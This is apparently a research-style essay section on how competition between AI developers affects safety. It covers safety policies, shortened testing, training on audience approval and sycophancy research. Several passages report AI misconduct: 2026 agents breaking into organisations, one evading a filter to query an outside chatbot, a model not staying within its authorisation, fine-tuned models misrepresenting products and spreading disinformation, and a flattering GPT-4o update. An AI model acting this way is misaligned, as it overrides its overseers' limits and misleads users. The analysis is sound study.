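These were one-off decisions, so neither side could build a reputation or punish a betrayal. In the main results, the same model advised both sides. When different models advised the two sides, the rate of best outcomes was about 6 points lower, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

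### How seriously experts take the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between so that they can revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which covered developers or states that race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

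The surveyed experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those thresholds are very far apart, so an expert thinking of financial losses could give a high figure without expecting mass deaths. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about 7%. That was one of the largest drops for any risk, so the experts may have considered competition unusually manageable. But the survey did not specify the precautions, and each expert may have imagined different ones.

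Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so these numbers come from between 34 and 163 raters per risk, not the full panel. People who specialise in a risk may be especially worried about it. When the whole panel could pick three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular. The survey also treated competitive dynamics and AI misalignment as separate risks, so it does not estimate how much the first contributes to the second.

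### Safety policies that take account of rivals

Developers' conduct is more direct evidence than a survey or a game, but like the experiment with volunteers, it includes no case without competition. Every frontier developer has had rivals for years, so we cannot observe how the same company would have behaved alone. When a company blames its rivals for a decision, that may be its real reason or a convenient excuse.

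Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead committed to publishing its plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

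In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This resembles the upper right-hand cell of the prisoner's dilemma, where the careful player gets nothing. The simple game leaves out Anthropic's further claim that the public would also be worse off if the careful developer dropped back. That claim depends on Anthropic really being more careful than its rivals, and most developers probably believe something similar about themselves.

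Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy links a weaker promise to competition more plainly than any other such change, but it does not prove that competition was the cause. Anthropic also pointed to slow progress by governments, and to security measures that it thought no company could put in place without outside help, a problem it would have faced even without rivals. The exception for rivals was also not entirely new. The October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite made the exception much wider, because a company in a close race seldom has a significant lead.

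The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has a narrower clause. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

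The last condition matters most. If every developer followed it, none could use such a clause to undercut another. The least careful company could still lead the others to lower their standards towards its own, but not all the way. OpenAI also has to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would learn when it had lowered a safeguard in response to a competitor. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but not that any model received weaker safeguards as a result.

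A company might also follow every word of its policy but rush the required tests.

### Shortened tests

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, 2025) reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months. One of them told the newspaper that they had found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

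Both explanations could be true, so the number of days spent testing is only a rough measure of how careful a developer is. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but it helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to look for, which are the ones that extra months of testing might reveal.

The timing of an earlier case is more suggestive. The *Washington Post* (2024), in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, reported that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. This fits the idea that Google's schedule determined how long the tests could last, but companies without close rivals also set launch dates and rush to meet them. A comparison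 of many releases would provide better evidence by showing whether tests were shorter when a competitor was about to launch something similar.

### Pauses

In the summer of 2026, developers also slowed down in ways we would not expect from the simple prisoner's dilemma. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

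A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer.

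OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is a failure of direct alignment, and OpenAI appears to have found it before customers did.

Anthropic paused some work as well. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier it had replaced its pledge to pause with a weaker promise, but it still paused when it saw a reason to.

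These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition makes developers careless, which holds that a developer will rush whatever happens. A pause delays revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI had little reason to assume that every rival would wait, because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India described.

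But the pauses are weaker evidence that developers care about rare or distant dangers. Most came after something had visibly gone wrong, when OpenAI had other reasons to stop, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. A model that exceeds its authority is also a worse product, so withholding it may be good business even in a fierce race. These pauses therefore do not test the race models' prediction that developers will neglect precautions that take time and bring no commercial benefit.

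The August pause was also short. On 3 September, six days after restarting its large training run, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. It restricted access to the model's most powerful cyber tools, so it did not abandon all precaution to make up for lost time. The September pause is more demanding because it has no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition that depends on its own judgement and does not include what its rivals do in the meantime.

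## What AI systems learn when they are trained to win customers, votes and attention

Competition can affect how AI systems are trained as well as how carefully developers check them. When a developer rewards a model for winning over an audience, the model may pick up habits that help it do so, even if nobody asked for them.

### How an audience's choice becomes a training signal

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to write its sales pitches. It gives the model a product description, collects two pitches, and asks shoppers which one makes them keener to buy. The shop discards the losing pitch and adjusts the model to make text like the winner slightly more probable, then repeats this for a thousand products. If the winning pitches tend to be clearer, the model learns to write more clearly. It also learns to promise features that the products lack if the winning pitches tend to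 do so, unless another part of the training discourages it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention. The models had three tasks: selling electronics using Amazon's product descriptions, writing campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and writing social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

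The audience was artificial too. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, played 20 characters, each of whom read a pair of messages, commented on them and chose one. The message with more votes won. El and Zou compared two ways of training on the results:

- **Rejection fine-tuning:** The model learns to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Training minimises −log π(m | a), where π(m | a) is the probability that the model gives to the winning text m for item a.
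- **Text feedback:** The model also learns to predict what all 20 characters wrote about the two messages. This adds a term −log π(t | a, m₁, m₂) for each comment t.

Neither formula has a term for truth, and the instruction to be faithful appears only in the prompt, so a winning message counts the same whether it is true or false.

### What the models learned

Training usually made the models more popular. The Qwen model trained with text feedback beat its untrained version 57.5% of the time on social media and 53.0% in elections, but only 50.5% in sales. A tie would be 50%. Llama won 52.4% of the time on social media, 54.9% in elections and 55.9% in sales.

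El and Zou then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresentation** | 0.91% to 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| **Elections: populist language** | 26.69% to 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8.5%) |
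| **Elections: disinformation** | 5.70% to 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| **Social media: unsafe encouragement** | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| **Social media: disinformation** | 1.66% to 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Most of these harms were rare before training, so the relative changes look much larger than the absolute ones. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was the same before and after training. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation is better supported, because the count went from about 17 posts to about 49 and all three checks agreed closely. But Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell, so gaining popularity does not always require more disinformation.

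"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number that was missing from the source, so it counted true figures from elsewhere and missed false statements that contained no number. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave 80. The check for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back". Some candidates would want such phrases, and a model that supplies them is directly aligned with those candidates, whatever the effect on politics. The clearest failures of direct alignment are in sales, where the models were instructed to stay true to the product description. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description never mentioned silicone.

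Most of the competitive success that El and Zou describe as "achieved at the cost of alignment" probably did not depend on the harmful content. Even if every pitch that GPT-4o flagged had won its contest, instead of about half of them, that would explain only 1.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better. The paper's abstract makes sales and deception look more closely linked by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise came from a different training method, text feedback.

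The simulated audience is another weakness. Its characters came from a set of personas that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They saw only the messages, so they could not check whether the claims were true. Real shoppers can return a product or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and location, misrepresentation and populist language still rose by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

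El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches, but not its other outputs, with real people. They showed 38 participants up to 25 pairs of pitches each, and 520 of the 925 choices (56.2%) favoured the trained model, close to its result with the simulated shoppers. They treated every choice as independent in their significance test, although each person made many choices, so the result is less certain than it looks. The test also measured only the pitches' appeal, since participants had no way to tell which were accurate. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation.

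Both models are also far smaller than those frontier developers sell. A more capable model might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or it might be better at finding falsehoods that win approval. The experiment shows that training on approval can make a model less honest even when it is prompted to be truthful, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products.

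### OpenAI's flattering update

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than they deserve. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

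OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. On this account, GPT-4o's training included a restraint that El and Zou's models lacked, but the update left it too weak.

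Users' approval then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and found that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive reactions. A trial that measures whether users are pleased is unlikely to detect excessive flattery. OpenAI later said the decision was wrong and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

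People disagreed about what kind of failure this was. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery. An essay in the newsletter jasmi.news in May 2025 instead attributed the failure to conflicts between safety and product goals, and between what users say they want and what they click on. It argued that the model was not the problem, because OpenAI could make it flatter users less and soon did.

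Adler's description fits the definition of direct alignment better, since the model did not do what OpenAI had written down. But the essay explains why this happened. OpenAI had chosen a reward that was easy to collect and only partly matched its aims, like the arrest records in predictive policing. It is less clear whether rivals influenced that choice, since OpenAI's account does not mention them and a company would want to know what its users like even without competitors.

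### Whether users want flattery, and what it does to them

The April update was unusual, but milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time.

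In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, participants rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality.

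Part of this harm is an externality, because the other person in the quarrel may never get an apology. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which participants regularly discussed personal problems for three weeks with an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging. Those with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no better or worse. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. However, people may use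 a chatbot for much longer than three weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Counting returning users would therefore give a developer a reason to choose flattery that asking about useful advice might not. Still, almost half of the participants preferred another style, so a more critical chatbot would also have potential customers.

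The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the choices of people who had leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made their errors slightly smaller. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand to predict the effect, 82% expected the opposite.

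This is probably because a flattering adviser can still mention something its user has overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by telling the chatbot to be even more sycophantic. The moderating effect shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than if they had decided alone. So flattery influenced their choices, but less than the useful information in the conversation did. A quarrel with a friend may be different, because people have more pride at stake and there may be fewer facts to learn.

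Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether the market was making flattery worse. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of the models flattered users, but flattery did not increase significantly among models released since 2024. Users found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference is only weakly significant.

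These findings are compatible with those of Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues, who compared flattering models with neutral or critical ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering model with a more flattering one. The studies suggest that many users like flattery only up to a point, and that companies may already supply roughly the amount users like. If so, companies are not competing to flatter users more and more. But that amount could still be too high for users' own good, and it doesn't reflect the interests of the people they have quarrelled with.

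### Advertising in chatbots

Companies that sell advertising have a further reason to care about their users' attention. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* described how they work. The ads appear below the answer and are labeled as sponsored. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. It doesn't show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, and the more expensive plans have no ads.

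By the end of August, ChatGPT ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads were available in 89 countries by 21 October and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI has also been testing agents sponsored by businesses since September, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Such an agent presumably acts for the business that pays for it, so users would need to know when they were talking to one.

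OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It promised this before it launched ads, as The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported, and again in October when it introduced ads with pictures. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the ad. Using a separate model for ads should make it easier to keep advertisers from influencing the answers, but it does not prove that OpenAI has done so.

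Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* named two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, that are helping to keep ads away from unsuitable conversations. This protects advertisers' reputations, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT recommends their products too often. To test that directly, researchers could ask the same model the same questions on plans with and without ads, before and after a company starts a campaign, and count how often the answers recommend that company.

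Advertising could change a chatbot's answers even if advertisers can't buy recommendations. When a user pays a fixed monthly fee, each extra message costs the provider money, but when the provider shows ads, an extra message can earn money. That would give the provider an incentive to train its model to prolong conversations, which would change every user's answers. Nothing in OpenAI's descriptions of its ads suggests that it does this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that letting companies pay for a higher place in ChatGPT's recommendations would be "catastrophic". A promise that covers only advertisers' influence, however, would not rule out training the model to prolong conversations.

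Ads do help cover the cost of serving people who cannot afford a subscription. The Decoder cites estimates from early 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it.

### Which of these harms need a rival

A company with no competitors could do much of what this section describes. In El and Zou's training, both competing messages came from the same model, so the only shop in town could use the method to make people buy more. GPT-4o learned from users' thumbs-up ratings, which a company can collect without having competitors. A monopolist with a free product would also want advertising revenue, and its users couldn't switch to another product if the ads became intrusive.

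Rivalry may still have made some of these harms more likely. Search Engine Journal linked OpenAI's turn to advertising to its finances, including about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments it was considering over eight years. A developer without rivals might not need to build so much so quickly. But it would also have investors, and according to The Decoder, the need to justify OpenAI's valuation to its investors was a likely reason for the ads.

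The effect of having a rival is clearer in elections. Suppose two candidates use the untrained Llama model and get half the votes each. If one switches to the version trained with text feedback, that candidate gets 54.9% in El and Zou's simulation. The other can regain the lost votes by switching too, which returns both to 50%. Neither has gained votes, but the share of their statements with populist language has risen from 23% to 25%. A candidate who alone went back to the untrained model would fall to 45.1%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a monopolist can't face because it can drop a harmful practice without losing customers to a rival. El and Zou trained each model only once, so they did not find out whether the harm would keep growing if the candidates kept retraining against each other.

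Flattery could involve a similar trap. If many users prefer it, a company that reduces it alone may lose them to competitors, even if every company would rather they all reduced it together. The flat trend that Conlon and Schwardmann found does not rule this out, since competition could keep flattery steady rather than increase it. Users can also leave a chatbot they dislike for a rival, so the trap depends on how many users want flattery.

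A supplier that serves all the competitors can sometimes remove the pressure to train AI to win, by refusing to do it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's training service rejected the job, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks. If every candidate depended on OpenAI, none would fall behind for lack of this training. But anyone can download Qwen and Llama and train them without permission.

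## When competition between AI providers improves alignment with users

A user who doubts one chatbot's advice can ask another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can give her all the benefits of a perfectly aligned system, even if every available system is misaligned. The main condition is that the systems are misaligned in different directions, so that their biases can cancel out.

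### How opposite biases cancel out

In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI assistants from drug companies. Each company prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug and one assistant. The doctor cares only about her patient's health, h. Company A's goal is h + b, where b is 0.2 if she prescribes drug A and −0.2 if she prescribes drug B. Company B's goal is h − b. With invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes are worth:

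| | Doctor (h) | Company A (h + b) | Company B (h − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient suits A, gets A** | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Patient suits A, gets B** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Patient suits B, gets A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Patient suits B, gets B** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each company would rather sell its own drug, even to a patient who needs the other one, so neither company's assistant is aligned with the doctor. But in every row, the doctor's number is the average of the companies' numbers.

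Now suppose drug B suits 60% of patients, and the assistants can tell which ones but the doctor can't. Without advice, she prescribes B to everyone and scores 0.62 on average. If she knew which drug suited each patient, she would score 0.7. Company B would like to keep her ignorant, because the truth would lower its average by 0.08. But the truth would raise company A's average by 0.24, so company A has a reason to tell her. The two changes average to a gain of 0.08, which equals the doctor's own gain. So whenever the truth would help her, at least one company must benefit from telling it, which is the core of the proof.

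Without a rival, company A could exploit the doctor by having its assistant recommend drug A for every patient who needs it and for two-thirds of the others. Each patient recommended drug A would be equally likely to need either drug, so she would have no reason to reject the advice. Company A would sell its drug to 80% of her patients, and she would score only 0.62. If company B were also in the market, its assistant could tell her which of those patients needed drug B.

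The general condition allows any number of providers, and their biases need not cancel exactly. For every a and y,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

- a is the user's action, such as prescribing drug A.
- y is the state of the world, which she doesn't know, such as which drug suits the patient.
- u(a, y) is how good the result is for her, and Uᵢ(a, y) is how good it is for provider i.
- wᵢ is the weight on provider i. Weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.
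- c is a constant that raises or lowers every outcome equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best.
- ε is the largest error that remains.

The set of all weighted averages of the providers' goals is their convex hull. If each goal were a pin in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around the pins. The user's goal must lie inside the hull or within ε of it, but it need not be close to any one provider's goal. A new provider can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so the condition becomes easier to meet as providers join the market. The user doesn't have to know the weights. In the drug example, both weights are ½, and c and ε are zero.

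### What competition guarantees

In Collina and colleagues' model, providers first fix how their assistants will behave, much as a company does when it releases a model. The user then decides how to use the assistants. The three main theorems describe how well the user does in any Nash equilibrium between the providers.

In the first theorem, the user consults every assistant and makes the best use of what she learns. If a perfectly aligned assistant could have shown her the best action, she scores at most 2ε less than she would have with that assistant. In the drug example, ε is zero, so she scores the full 0.7.

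The second theorem allows for a user who is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. It assumes that she honestly reports her beliefs to the assistants and that her information overlaps with theirs, as when both have imperfect readings of the same thing. She then comes close to the best possible result if the conversation is long enough. However, the proof covers the worst cases and requires impractically long conversations. Even with two possible actions and ε = 0, the formula requires more than 10²² rounds to guarantee that her loss is below 0.25.

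The third theorem is closest to commercial practice. The user, or perhaps her employer, tries every assistant and then signs a contract for the one most useful to her. She again does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. This theorem needs no assumption about who knows what. If the assistant she would otherwise choose withheld useful information, another provider could gain by offering it.

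Providers in this model care about what the user does, regardless of whose assistant she uses. Real AI companies also want her subscription, which gives them a simpler reason to serve her well, as long as she can tell a good assistant from a bad one.

### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of misaligned systems can come closer to a person's goals than any single system. They had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person rating 1,000 moral dilemmas from the ETHICS dataset, then rephrased its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 slightly misaligned AIs. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. In a similar test on MovieLens film ratings, where the target was real people's average rating, the error was about 71% lower.

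The weights mattered, since a simple average of all 100 AIs did worse on MovieLens than the best single AI. The AIs were mostly variations on one set of instructions, which makes their errors likely to scatter around the target. But the results were similar when the researchers started from six different characters, including a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral dilemmas.

A third test compared nine language models from 2023 or earlier with American survey answers from the OpinionQA dataset. Weighted combinations of the models matched individual respondents' opinions better than the best single model did. This test was harder because the respondents were real people and nobody had designed the models to imitate them.

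All three tests measured average error, whereas ε in the theorems is the largest error across all actions and states. A combination that is right about most films could still be badly wrong about a few. The tests make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that ε is small enough for the guarantees to be useful.

### When users want different things

The theorems above cover a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the third theorem to users with different goals. It compares personalised models, which can treat each user differently (such as a chatbot that remembers its users), with anonymous models, which behave the same way towards everybody (such as a model that anyone can download).

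The paper's weaker condition splits each provider's goal into a separate part for each user. Each user's goal must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. With personalised models, this is enough for every user to do nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all providers share. With anonymous models, there can be equilibria in which no user learns anything useful. A provider may withhold a fact from every user because it would lead some of them to do something the provider dislikes.

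Anonymous models can serve everyone well under a stronger condition and some further assumptions. The stronger condition is that some providers' goals are each close to a weighted combination of the users' goals. In a test that treated demographic groups in OpinionQA as users, the errors were about 40% larger for this condition than for the weaker one. Anonymous markets are also more fragile, because one new user with unusual goals can remove the guarantee for everyone else.

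Personalisation is only safe here because of competition. A sole provider could use it to exploit each user separately.

Users don't always choose a model themselves. For instance, Canva builds other companies' image models into its design software. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies markets in which platforms pick models from a shared pool and users pick a platform. It finds that adding a model to the pool can make users worse off.

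In their example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 for quality with the first group and 0.35 with the second, and model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. One platform offers model 1 and wins the first group, while the other offers model 2 and wins the second. Users get an average quality of 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average drops to 0.84.

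A third model that scored 0.92 for the first group and 0.76 for the second would have this effect. The platform with model 1 would switch to it and serve the first group slightly better. In this example, a platform earns its share of users multiplied by the quality they get. The other platform could earn 0.40 by keeping the second group, or 0.42 by also offering the new model and splitting all users with its rival. It would therefore switch too, and the second group's quality would fall from 0.80 to 0.76.

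Platforms are especially likely to converge on one model when most users want the same thing. Suppose one model scores at least 0.1 higher than any other with the largest group of users, and models' scores with everyone else differ by at most 0.1. If that group makes up two-thirds of users, it is an equilibrium for every platform to offer that model. Wei and colleagues also design training methods to help a new provider build a model that platforms will adopt. But their example shows that platforms may adopt a model that makes users worse off on average. If all platforms adopt the same model, users also lose the variety of biases that Collina and colleagues' theorems depend on.

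### When the guarantee fails

Suppose a firm with the same goal as company B takes over company A's assistant. Each provider would now lose 0.08 if the doctor learned the truth, so both can stay silent in equilibrium, which returns her score to 0.62. The error ε has risen from zero to 0.2, so the theorems guarantee her only 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, less than she scores without any advice.

Chatbots seem to share at least one bias, since Conlon and Schwardmann found flattery in every model they checked. A weighted average of flattering chatbots still flatters, so it may not match the preferences of a user who wants blunt advice, however many chatbots she consults.

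Competition between opposite biases also fails if the user can't judge the advice she gets. The theorems assume that she knows how each assistant behaves and draws the right conclusions from its advice. If the doctor can't tell honest recommendations from dishonest ones, each assistant can recommend its own drug every time, and she learns nothing. She may catch a dishonest assistant if patients recover within a week, but probably not if the harm takes ten years to appear. El and Zou's simulated shoppers had the same problem because they couldn't check the sales pitches. Collina and colleagues add that their results may need revision as AI agents start to adapt during use, because providers could then no longer commit to fixed behavior.

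The number of providers a market needs depends on why they are misaligned. If every developer tries to match the user's goal and errs at random, a simple average of enough systems will come close to it. Collina and colleagues calculate that with ten possible actions, ten possible states and a tolerated error of 0.1, a 95% chance of success takes about 415 independent systems. Weighting the systems better might reduce that number, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress at the frontier.

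Two providers can still be enough if their biases are opposed. The companies in the drug example have opposed biases because each prescription goes to only one of them. In Collina and colleagues' simulations of small markets, adding a second provider usually helped the user significantly. But if two AI companies both want users to spend more time with chatbots, adding the second doesn't correct the first one's bias.

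The user's own goal may also be too narrow. If the doctor ignores the risk that a drug will breed resistant bacteria, perfect competition will lead providers to offer her an AI that ignores it too.

### The race to the top

Users can seldom see how carefully a developer guards against rare dangers, but an AI researcher choosing between job offers may know a good deal about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that competition for such people will improve the whole industry. He calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says it means getting AI companies to compete on safety, although he accepts that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom.

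When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Amodei believes customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

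If Amodei is right, some precautions reduce a developer's competitiveness less than they seem to. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k points, and k would be lower for a precaution that attracts good researchers. This could apply even to precautions that customers don't notice.

Customers may instead push providers toward weaker safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Amodei was replying in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine actions that he thought undermined Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One was to keep Anthropic's Mythos-class models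 from general release between February and June while it strengthened their cyber safeguards. He estimated that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

Amodei also said the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that Anthropic therefore has to race towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages other companies to race too. He considers this a bad trade if the best practices available are still far from adequate, as he believes they are. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

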